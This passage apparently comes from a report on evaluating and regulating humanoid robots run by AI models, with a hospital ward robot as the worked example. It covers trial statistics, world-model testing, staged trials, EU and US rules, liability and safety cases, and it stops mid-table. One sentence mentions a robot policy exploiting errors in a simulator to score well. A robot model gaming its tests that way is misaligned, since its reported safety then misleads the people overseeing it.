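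Small samples make many other results hard to interpret. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a model called ACT succeeded in 18% of 50 trials under familiar conditions and 8% of 40 under unfamiliar ones. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) describes 31 hand-picked runs with a real robot, and the researchers sensibly decline to treat the success rate as an estimate of performance.

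Some of the best-known results come only from the maker. Figure's 56% in 30 unfamiliar homes is one example. The Allen Institute for AI reports in *MolmoB0T* (2026) that its own model succeeded in 79.2% of real tests, more than double the rate of a Physical Intelligence model. Physical Intelligence tested its own model on household tasks that an outsider had proposed, such as washing a greasy pan, but it first trained the model further for those tasks.

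At a success rate of 50%, the ward robot would fail 30 times a day. It may do much better, because it has one job in one place and could use a library of tested skills, but the supplier has to show this on a ward. None of these tests measures how many injuries occur per hour near people.

### Simulation and learned world models

Simulation is the cheapest way to get more trials. *RoboDojo* (2026) puts each model through 2,100 simulated runs, some with changes in lighting, clutter and objects. Simulation also lets testers put a virtual child in the robot's path without endangering anyone.

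A simulated test result is misleading if the simulator leaves out whatever causes the real failure, such as a worn joint or a reflective floor. In *MolmoB0T*, training on more kinds of objects kept improving the model's performance in simulation, but its real-world performance soon levelled off. Results from a small simulation may not even carry over to a larger one. In *What Actually Matters?*, Hammele, Huber and colleagues (2026) took settings that had helped in smaller tests and tried them on 100 household tasks, but the benefits didn't carry over uniformly.

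A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each movement. The model controlling the robot selects an action, the world model generates the next pictures, and this repeats until the task ends. Another AI model then classifies the generated video as a success or failure.

Such tests can rank robot models well. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real results, where 1 is perfect. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six models evaluated on the same 90 sessions.

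Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with the real ones. If three models really succeed 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and the world model predicts 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is exactly 1. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made this kind of error, making tasks easier than they were in reality.

World models are also weakest at simulating physical contact, which is where injuries happen. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that their world model reproduced arm movements well but contact between objects less realistically. Video also doesn't measure force. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar robot-control models may give inaccurate results for one that gets into new situations or exploits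 an error in the simulation.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used a world model to look for unsafe behaviour in its own robot models. This is a good use of the method, because a danger seen in a generated video can be recreated with a real robot to check it. Finding no dangers in the videos is much weaker evidence about the robot's safety.

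### Staged hazards, near misses and supervised trials

Staged hazards save time because testers don't have to wait for a dangerous moment. Suppose somebody steps in front of the ward robot once in 100 hours, and an injury follows only if the runtime monitor then fails. To keep such injuries below one per million hours, the monitor must fail less than once in 10,000 of these events. By the rule of three, showing this takes 30,000 staged events without a failure. If a machine pushes a dummy into the robot's path once a minute, the test lasts 500 hours instead of three million.

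The test is misleading if the dummy always approaches in the same way, or if real people step out more often than once in 100 hours. If they do so ten times as often, the injury rate is ten times as high. The test also covers only the hazards that somebody thought to stage.

Counting near misses can help find other failures. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) argued that testers of driverless cars should count crashes instead of deaths, which would take about a million miles. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal.

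On a ward, a near miss could be any contact below the injury limits or any protective stop with a person within half a metre. If there were one serious injury for every 100 near misses, 30,000 hours without a near miss would support the same claim as three million hours without an injury. Twenty robots running day and night would accumulate those 30,000 hours in about two months. But nobody knows the ratio for humanoids, and there are probably more serious injuries per near miss among frail patients, who are less protected than people in cars with airbags. The robot should also record near misses automatically, because a drop in reports may only mean that nurses have stopped reporting them.

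Of these methods, only supervised trials include the real ward and the people in it. In RoboArena's simple version, a specially trained evaluator runs each new model first, ready to intervene, and other evaluators get it only if the model passes.

The supervisor can make the robot look safer than it is by preventing failures that would happen without her, so the hospital should count every intervention as a failure unless a review shows that it was unnecessary. People may also behave more carefully while she is there. Good results in an easy setting don't show that the robot will do well in a harder one.

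### A staged trial for the ward robot

The numbers in this example are starting points that a hospital would have to adapt.

| Stage | Where and with whom | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier's test hall, with dummies | 30,000 staged events |
| 2 | Supply room and corridor, with staff only; supervisor beside the robot | 300 deliveries |
| 3 | Shelves by the patients' doors, in the daytime; supervisor beside the robot | 3,000 deliveries |
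| 4 | Bedsides of patients who agree, in the daytime; supervisor beside the robot | 300 bedside visits |
| 5 | The whole ward at all hours; a nurse within reach, but no separate supervisor | 3,000 deliveries |

At 60 deliveries a day, six of them to bedsides, stages 2 to 5 take at least 155 days. The same rules apply in each of these stages:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious injury, any fall, a stop button that fails, or a wrong drug that gets past the barcode check | Halt the trial, and start again at stage 1 after a repair |
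| The robot touches a patient unintentionally, or the supervisor has to prevent it | Go back one stage |
| Ten or more deliveries in a block of 300 need help | Pause, find the cause and repeat the block |
| None of these by the end of the stage | Move to the next stage |

A robot that needs help on average once in 100 deliveries has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing help ten or more times in a block of 300, so a pause triggered at ten almost certainly means that something is wrong.

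If the robot works 12 hours a day in stages 2 to 4 and around the clock in stage 5, the trial covers about 2,500 hours. A robot that falls once in 1,000 hours would have less than a one in ten chance of finishing the trial without a fall. But even a trial with no serious injuries supports only the claim that they happen less than once per 800 hours or so. Any stronger claim has to rest on the staged events, separate tests of safeguards such as the barcode check, and limits on the robot's job.

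The supplier shouldn't change the software during a stage. The hospital should set the thresholds before the trial starts and let someone who didn't choose the robot decide whether it has met them. Otherwise, people who have spent months on the project may be tempted to explain away the first fall.

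## Which laws and standards apply, and what they leave out

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a trial like this one for a robot that fetches supplies. The legal requirements depend on where the robot works and what its maker says it is for, so the same 70 kg humanoid comes under partly different rules if its maker sells it for homes.

Laws are binding, while standards are technical documents that makers usually follow by choice. The EU connects the two through harmonised standards. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a machine built to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. A maker can ignore the standard but must then show in another way that its machine is safe. American courts and inspectors often use standards as evidence of what a careful company would have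 done.

### Standards written for other places

| Standard | Scope | Status | Ward humanoid | Home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 | Outside | Outside |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, but not medical devices | Published | Doubtful | Inside |
| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots in homes and businesses, but not medical applications | Final draft in June 2026 | Probably inside | Inside |
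| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft in June 2026 | Outside | Outside |

ISO 10218 is the most detailed standard. Its Part 2 grew from 72 to 223 pages in the revision, according to the Robot Today trade article *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. The standard now applies the word "collaborative" to a robot together with its task and workspace, not to the robot alone. That reasoning suits a hospital, where a robot that is safe in the supply room may be dangerous beside a patient's bed.

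But ISO 10218 covers only industrial environments, as the German standards body DIN states in *Robotics* (2024). Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, adds that the standard is still organised around robot cells, and calls for safety zones that move with the robot and the people near it. His company sells software for such zones, but he is right about the gap. An ISO 10218 certificate for the ward robot is useful evidence about its arms and safety circuits, but that evidence was gathered for industrial settings rather than a ward.

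ISO 13482 comes closer, but the 2014 edition excludes industrial robots, medical devices and flying robots (ISO, 2014). The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends to commercial service robots. Fetching saline probably counts as a commercial service, since a hotel robot could do the same job with towels, but someone could argue that it is a medical application. AI Frontiers' *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* describes the standard as updated in 2025, although ISO still listed the revision as a draft in June 2026. A supplier that claims to meet "the new ISO 13482" should say which text it used.

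ISO 25785-1 is the standard that deals directly with balance. The draft described in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* excludes consumer and medical robots. It also does not cover a ward with visitors, though it might cover a locked basement storeroom. Robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator are excluded too, so the draft would not cover a humanoid that people always drive remotely, even in a warehouse.

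Robot Today expects ISO to publish the standard in 2026 or 2027. In *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025 and would end in mid-2028. The later date seems more likely because the draft still has to pass an ISO-wide vote and final approval. A European version has been in preparation since January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Meanwhile, makers can use TR R15.108, a voluntary American report on the hazards of legged and balancing robots.

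### Hazards that develop between a person and a robot

Even where ISO 13482 applies, it may do little to establish whether a robot is safe. The revised standard covers hazard identification, risk assessment and intended uses. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the South Korean technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee says it has no binding pass criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that arise as a person and a robot react to each other. For example, a patient might get used to steadying herself on the robot's arm, and one day the robot might step back. A contact test on the arm wouldn't reveal this hazard.

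Part of the criticism is unreasonable because ISO writes standards but can't enforce them. The lack of test methods is more serious, because two makers could both claim to have assessed the hazard after doing very different amounts of work. People who write about these robots are aware of at least some of the dangers. For example, a consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body, lists falling over and incorrect autonomous decisions.

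Lee also rejects the remedy of restricting where the robot works. A hospital can narrow a ward robot's job, but a home robot is useful only if it copes with children, visitors, pets and clutter. He also objects that older people, often the intended users, have little part in writing the standard, so other people decide whose way of walking counts as normal.

The engineering association IEEE has begun work on part of this problem with its *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, which will be voluntary and will address the risks of sustained contact with robots in homes, schools and care. According to van der Hoeven's *IEEE Report Calls for New Standards to Safely Integrate Humanoid Robots*, IEEE's humanoid study group found that current standards fall short for humanoids in hospitals, schools and homes. Oitzman reports that, besides its work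 on balance, the group wants guidelines on training users and on robot behaviour that people can interpret.

China has gone furthest in treating humanoids as a separate category. According to Robot Today, the country's industry ministry presented a national standard system for humanoids on 28 February 2026, and more than 120 institutions and companies contributed to it. The system's six parts cover common terms, AI models and their data, limbs and components, complete machines, safety and ethics, and applications such as healthcare and household service.

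A Chinese "standard system" is normally a framework under which committees write the individual standards, so Robot Today probably overstates this one by calling it a complete national standard. A supplier should therefore name the individual standard its robot meets. The system also grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. A high grade might show that the robot can handle varied tasks, but not that it is unlikely to fall on a patient.

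### The ward robot under EU law

In December 2026, the ward robot still comes under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The maker has to assess the risks, meet a list of health and safety requirements, document this and attach a CE mark. A CE mark is not a government approval, because for most machines the maker does all of this without an outside check.

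The regulation exempts machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, but a hospital ward is unlikely to count as a laboratory. It also lets makers demonstrate non-compliant machines at trade fairs if they protect the people present and display a sign stating that the machines don't comply. A hospital that wants to buy a robot it saw at a fair therefore still has to check that the maker can legally sell it.

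Some machines do need an assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body. For a robot with AI, this also affects whether the AI Act treats the AI as "high-risk", the category with the strictest duties. AI that forms part of a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, includes any component whose failure would endanger people's health or safety.
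2. The product has to undergo a third-party assessment under the law that governs it.

The ward robot's VLA meets the first condition because its failure could send the robot into a patient. The maker can't avoid this by calling the VLA a convenience feature. The second condition is harder to judge. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, machinery that needs an outside assessment includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Parltrack, a legislation-tracking site, lists a similar category for machines with such systems built in.

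The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the term could cover only software that keeps learning in use, or also models that stopped learning before delivery, as most do. On the narrow reading, the ward robot's maker could certify it without an outside body, and the robot's AI wouldn't be classed as high-risk. Testing companies would gain business from the broad reading, but it is also better for safety, because a network that has stopped learning is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

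Under this wording, a robot with good safeguards may get less outside scrutiny. Suppose a laser scanner and a simple program keep the ward robot away from people. Machine learning then doesn't perform that safety function, so the maker may not need a notified body. That is reasonable for collisions, but no outsider then has to check the planner, which could still choose potassium chloride. A learned balance controller complicates the classification, because an emergency stop that makes the robot sit down depends on it. The hospital should ask the supplier which category it put the robot in, and why.

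Duties for high-risk AI in machinery will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the AI Act's main regime and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and will cover areas including risk management, human oversight, logs and incident reports. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation on occupational risks, explains that makers should then need only one conformity assessment. The new Machinery Regulation may apply for up to 18 months before these AI requirements do.

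The Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry over the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. The maker may therefore have to build a robot that people can supervise, even though neither law requires the hospital to assign anyone to supervise it. Employment law protects the nurses and national health law protects the patients, but the details vary by country.

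The AI Act has a separate list of high-risk uses, and the duties for these uses start on 2 December 2027. Robot Today expects the list to cover humanoids in hospitals and factories. It seems unlikely to cover a robot that only fetches supplies, though it could if the robot also recognised patients' emotions or helped to triage emergencies.

Much of the guidance is still missing. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, but these date from May, before the final Omnibus. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from the EU's machinery expert group, show that in April the first list of harmonised standards under the new regulation had not yet appeared. IBF Solutions, which advises on CE marking, expected the Commission's full guide in the last quarter of 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to assess risks against current technical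 standards and scientific knowledge until harmonised standards exist.

### Updates and security

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after its sale generally takes on the maker's duties. A modification is substantial if the maker didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A hospital that replaced the supplied language model with its own could take on those duties.

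If the maker planned its quarterly model updates from the start, they may not count as substantial modifications. But its original risk assessment then has to cover models that don't exist yet, which is realistic only if a runtime monitor limits what any of them can make the machine do.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report security faults that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Act's main duties, including secure design and security updates, start on 11 December 2027. A hospital that buys a drone or robot before then should have the contract state how long the maker will provide security updates.

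### The same robot in a European home

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum clearly fits this description, but it is unclear from the text whether a 70 kg humanoid that folds towels does.

If it doesn't, the home robot follows the same route as the ward robot. If it does, the Radio Equipment Directive probably applies because the robot has Wi-Fi, and the maker can usually do its own assessment of injury risk. The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply, because under the Omnibus a third-party assessment doesn't count if it covers only risks, such as radio interference, that don't affect health and safety. The same humanoid could therefore get less outside scrutiny in a home with a baby than on a staffed ward.

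A buyer can find out which route the maker chose, because the EU declaration of conformity has to list the laws the product meets. The General Product Safety Regulation fills some gaps by requiring consumer products to be safe, with attention to children and older people. No authority has to approve the robot before it is sold.

Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* describes a report recommending that the British government go further and enforce standards for home care robots through legislation and certification. That would address Lee's complaint about enforcement, but someone would still have to write the tests.

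### Who regulates the robot in the United States

| Agency | What it covers | Ward humanoid | Home humanoid | Approval before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Dangers to employees | Nurses and other staff, but not patients or visitors | Mostly not | No |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Consumer products | Normally not | Yes | No |
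| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices | Only if the maker intends a medical use | Same | For many riskier devices |

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots and relies mainly on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure employees. An inspector could cite ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. Patients depend on other rules, such as Medicare's requirement that participating hospitals provide care in a safe setting, which has no specific provision for robots that can fall over.

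The FDA's role depends on what the maker intends the robot to do. A robot that carries saline is probably not a medical device, but one whose maker says it lifts patients or detects strokes probably is. The hospital should be wary of a supplier that sells the robot as a porter while its salespeople talk about patient monitoring.

No federal agency has to approve a home humanoid as physically safe before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission acts mostly after products are sold. A company has to report to it within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, and the commission can seek a recall. This works best if injuries are frequent enough to reveal a pattern, which they may not be in the first few thousand homes. The Federal Communications Commission authorises the robot's radio equipment and restricts new foreign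 models, but it doesn't test whether the robot could injure someone by falling on them.

### When several parties contribute to an injury

Suppose an owner tells her robot to put a hot pan "out of the way", and it puts the pan on the floor, where a visiting toddler burns his hand. One company built the robot, and another developed the language model that controls it. AI Frontiers argues that liability law assumes clear human oversight and predictable products, so it is uncertain whether the owner, the manufacturer or the model developer would have to pay.

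The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI models, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A person claiming compensation for an injury doesn't have to prove that a company was careless, but does have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

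| Party | Why it could be liable | What it would probably argue |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | It sold a robot that does dangerous things when it receives an ordinary instruction | The model came from somebody else |
| Model developer | Its model was a defective component | The maker adapted the model or ignored its limits |
| Importer, if the maker is outside the EU | EU law lets the family claim from it as well | It had no control over the design |
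| Owner | She was careless with a toddler in the room | The maker promised that the robot understood ordinary speech |

If the maker and the developer are both liable, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between them. The owner's vague order doesn't reduce what the companies owe the child. If the owner had been burned instead, a court could reduce her compensation because of her carelessness. A model released free and outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a maker that builds it into a robot remains liable for the robot.

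Proving the defect is harder. A burn doesn't show whether the camera missed the toddler or the model misjudged where to put the pan, so a reliable log could decide the case. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if the robot broke safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the family may only have to show that a defect is likely.

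Most countries let makers argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A maker would struggle to use this defence for a type of mistake that appears in published tests, such as leaving a knife within a child's reach. Makers also stay liable for defects caused by updates they control.

A nurse who gave an order on the ward would rarely have to pay damages personally. The hospital is usually liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own, such as letting the robot carry hot liquids against the supplier's instructions. National law governs these claims, because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025.

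American product liability comes mainly from state law. An injured person can usually sue the maker over a defective design or a missing warning, and the owner or hospital for negligence. Courts have disagreed about whether software alone is a product, which makes a claim against the model developer less certain. Many states limit some defendants to paying their own share of the damages, so an injured person could lose part of the compensation if the developer had no money. An injured nurse normally receives workers' compensation instead of suing the hospital, but she can still sue the robot's maker.

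AI Frontiers is therefore right that much remains unsettled, but the uncertainty is mostly about how to prove liability and divide the cost. It would be surprising if everyone escaped liability because an AI model made the decision.

### Where the rules leave gaps

Most of these rules are for assessing one machine at a time. The Machinery Regulation also covers groups of machines that operate as "an integral whole", which might include a swarm doing one job together. That wording probably doesn't cover 20 hospital ward robots that make separate deliveries, even if one bad update could stop them all.

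The table uses EU law and international standards as they stand in December 2026. The United States has no federal safety standard for humanoids that would fill these gaps.

| Hazard | Closest rule or standard | Gap on the ward | Gap in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm strikes or traps somebody | Contact limits in ISO 10218 | Not written for frail patients or people in bed | Not written for children |
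| The robot falls on somebody | Draft of ISO 25785-1 | Excludes places open to visitors | Excludes consumer robots |
| An emergency stop makes the robot fall | General standards for emergency stops | No set way to bring a two-legged robot down safely | Same, and perhaps nobody able to press the button |
| The planner chooses a dangerous action | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements due by August 2028 | No pass mark for decisions; perhaps no outside check | The AI requirements may not apply at all |
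| A new model is less safe than the old one | Rule on substantial modifications | May not cover updates that the maker planned | Same |
| An intruder takes control | Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties start only in December 2027 | Same |
| A remote operator reacts too slowly | General duties to assess risk | No limit on delay or on robots per operator | Same |
| Someone comes to rely on the robot in a dangerous way | Revised ISO 13482; IEEE project | No binding limits or tests | Same |
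| One fault affects a whole fleet | Machinery rules for linked machines | Probably don't cover robots that work separately | Don't cover thousands of homes with the same software |

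## Writing the safety case and checking it in service

Because the law has so many gaps, a hospital largely has to decide for itself whether the ward robot is safe enough. The safety case should explain that decision clearly enough for an outsider to find mistakes in the reasoning. Safety cases are much older than language models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

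They also warn of "paper safety", where people write the document only to confirm a decision they have already made. To avoid this, the hospital should start writing before it buys the robot and keep the document up to date until the robot is scrapped. An early draft can list what is missing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, which has to decide whether to fund more work. The case claims only that the agent could be safe to deploy once certain controls are in place and have passed their tests.

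### The five parts

| Part | What it is | Example from the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that could be true or false | If the robot picks up the wrong bag, it gets out of the supply room with it less than once in 1,000 times |
| Argument | The reason why the evidence supports the claim | The door opens only if the barcode matches the order |
| Evidence | A test result, record or analysis | Testers tried 3,000 wrong bags, and the door stayed shut every time |
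| Assumption | Something the argument needs but the evidence doesn't show | Every bag has the right barcode |
| Doubt | A specific way in which the claim could be false | A nurse props the door open on a busy shift |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for defeaters, for safety monitors and for systems that change over time. The hospital should collect doubts from its nurses, because whoever writes the safety case has probably never seen the door propped open.

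The argument linking evidence to a claim is easy to leave out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for leaving it out. On the ward, 3,000 rejected bags would be little evidence of safety if the supply room had a second door, because a bag could bypass the check.

### A safety case for the ward robot

The top claim has to be specific. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, it should identify the software versions, the tasks, the robot's body and tools, the place, who has authority, what the robot must achieve and how much risk is acceptable. For the ward robot, it could read:

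> One robot of this model, with software version 4.2 and its standard hands, fetches sealed supplies on Ward 7 at all hours, on the orders of logged-in nurses. It causes less than one serious injury per million operating hours and needs help with fewer than one delivery in 50.

One robot running day and night would take 114 years to reach a million hours, so no trial on the ward can confirm this directly. The hospital has to build it from narrower claims:

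| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Assumption most open to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The robot brings the right item to the right room | Barcode tests; the ward's own test set for decisions | Nurses notice a wrong room on the delivery form |
| It doesn't strike or trap anyone hard enough to injure them | 30,000 staged events with dummies; contact tests of each limb | Patients move as the dummies do |
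| It doesn't fall on anyone | A trial of 2,500 hours without a fall; emergency stops on one leg and with a load | It is no more likely to fall beside a bed than elsewhere |
| Staff can always stop it, and intruders can't control it | Tests of each button with the weakest expected user; attempts to take over the robot from the corridor | The testers tried the methods an intruder would use |
| These claims stay true in service | Logs, warning thresholds and a rule for updates | Somebody acts on the warnings |

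A reviewer should start by adding up the risks. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends this. If the limit were one serious injury per million hours, and wrong drugs, blows, falls and intruders each caused just under that, each risk would look acceptable alone, but the total would be almost four times the limit.

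The claim about falls is the weakest. The supplier might use the rule of three to argue that 2,500 hours without a fall mean less than one fall in about 830 hours. The robot makes six 30-second bedside visits a day, which add up to about 18 hours a year. If one fall in four is towards the bed, the robot will fall on a bed less than once in 180 years. The target allows one serious injury in 114 years, so the robot seems to pass.

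But the robot spent nearly all of those 2,500 hours away from patients' beds. At a bedside, it leans over a table, steps around cables and may have a patient pulling on its arm. The trial included only 600 bedside visits, about five hours in all. Those visits alone can't rule out one fall in every 200 visits. At 2,190 visits a year, that would mean 11 falls, almost three of them towards the bed.

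The real rate is probably much lower. But the trial is compatible with a fall on a bed once every 180 years or about once every four months, depending on whether the robot is more likely to fall at a bedside.

Even if the whole injury allowance were assigned to falls, the robot would need about 190,000 bedside visits without a fall to show that it meets the target, which would take about 85 years on the ward. A test hall with a bed, loose cables and a machine that tugs at the robot's arm could provide the same evidence in about 1,600 hours, if it imitated a real bedside well.

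Removing the visits is easier. The robot would leave everything on the shelves by the doors, and nurses would carry one delivery in ten the last few metres. The reviewer would then repeat the calculation for people in the corridor, most of whom can step back. A robot with a wide wheeled base would largely avoid the problem in both places.

The reviewer should also look for links between claims. For example, a protective stop that prevents a collision could make the robot fall. Some claims may be missing. None of the five claims covers a robot that stays beside the bed during a cardiac arrest, although the hospital's table lists that hazard.

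### What the existing models offer

Machine-safety standards usually set a required level of reliability and prescribe measures for reaching it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found that European machinery standards didn't consider machine learning for safety functions, and proposed replacing these fixed rules with safety cases.

UL 4600 takes this approach. Much of the 291-page edition by UL (2023) consists of prompts about what a safety case should address. Its publisher, ULSE, describes it as a framework for building a safety case, without fixed test criteria. ULSE also reports that Waymo and the self-driving truck developer Aurora cite it in their safety documents.

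A hospital learns fairly little from a supplier's statement that it follows UL 4600. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in 2021 by a principal contributor to the standard, the assessor must be independent but may work for the company, and the company needn't show the safety case to anyone. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that whoever writes the case also defines what "safe" means. The hospital therefore has to read the case itself and add its own prompts, because those in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), came from road vehicles and weren't meant to cover other machines fully.

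The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is narrower, covering only the component that uses machine learning. It has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written argument.

The hardest step is turning a safety requirement into something measurable. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 m from a crossing. They translate this into a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Following their guidance takes a lot of work even for a narrow job. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to one emergency-braking component, and the process requires 34 pieces of evidence.

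When a ward robot's planner decides whether to interrupt a family that has just had bad news, there is no such box to measure. The guidance also focuses on models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, and it assumes the requirements for the whole machine are already set. York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system, including what happens when it leaves its usual operating conditions, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023).

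### When the robot accepts new tasks

A safety case normally covers an application defined in advance, but a nurse can ask a general-purpose robot to do something new. No test can cover every such request, so industry panellists in *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) recommended building confidence from several layers of evidence instead of trying to prove perfect performance. Koopman, a safety engineer, raises two related questions in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025): who prevents misuse, and who deals with a machine that leaves its stated environment?

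The hospital can answer both by defining limits instead of listing every task. For example, the robot may carry one sealed item of up to 2 kg from an open shelf to a shelf by a patient's door. It could then carry blankets in a sealed bag without new approval, but would need approval to carry a cup of tea because the cup isn't sealed.

The robot also needs a check before each job. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes checking that the task matches the robot's tested abilities, the robot and its safeguards are working, the people and surroundings are as expected, the right person gave permission and the evidence is still valid. The system can then allow the job, restrict it, refuse it or ask a person. An ordinary program can check a load's weight and destination but can't reliably interpret a request like "just hold this for a second", so the robot should refuse requests that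 the program can't match to a permitted job.

Only a named person should be able to widen the limits, after adding the new hazards to the list and testing them. A general certificate for the robot can't replace this step. The same survey proposes six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5, which apply to a robot in a particular job and place. The robot's least supported safety-critical area limits its level, so the ward robot could have a higher level for shelf deliveries than for bedside visits.

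### Warnings, withdrawal and investigation

Once the robot is in service, the hospital has to check whether the claims are still true. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators give warning before harm occurs (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*). The standard doesn't accept lagging indicators alone. The thresholds here are examples.

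| What the hospital counts | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bags that the barcode check catches | Twice the trial's rate in a month | Find the cause before one gets through |
| Protective stops with a person within half a metre | Twice the trial's rate in a week | Slow the robot to 0.3 m/s |
| Stumbles from which the robot recovers | Twice the trial's rate in a week | Keep it away from occupied beds |
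| Falls | One | Withdraw the robot until an investigation ends |
| Serious injuries | One | Withdraw every robot with the same body or software |

The early responses are mild because small counts can double by chance. If a count suddenly drops to zero, somebody should check that the sensor still works. Ratiu and colleagues also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If the robot injures a patient when no leading indicator had reached its threshold, the hospital was tracking the wrong indicators.

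The person who can withdraw a robot from service shouldn't be the manager who bought it. Withdrawing a large fleet is harder than withdrawing one robot. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, founders of the research group Convergent Robotics, point out that it may require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent remote connection would make withdrawal faster, but it creates security and privacy risks.

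The log should contain the model's proposals, the permissions, the software versions, what the robot did and when anyone intervened. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for a robot data recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The log should also include tasks the robot completed unsafely, such as a delivery that arrived after the robot had brushed against a patient's oxygen tube.

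After an accident, staff should first make people safe, then preserve the evidence. The investigator should work for neither the supplier nor the ward, and should examine staffing and management decisions as well as the robot, because the last component that visibly failed may not be the main cause. The robot should return to service only after tests show that the repair works.

The hospital can rehearse an accident investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which one volunteer wore a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and used the robot's log to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A similar exercise on the ward would show whether investigators can tell from the log if the camera failed to detect a patient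 or the planner failed to account for a patient the camera had detected.

### Which changes reopen the case

The ward trial takes at least 155 days, while the maker may replace the model every three months. If every update restarted the whole trial, the robot would never finish it. The hospital needs a rule that matches the tests to the change:

| Change | Minimum before normal service |
|---|---|
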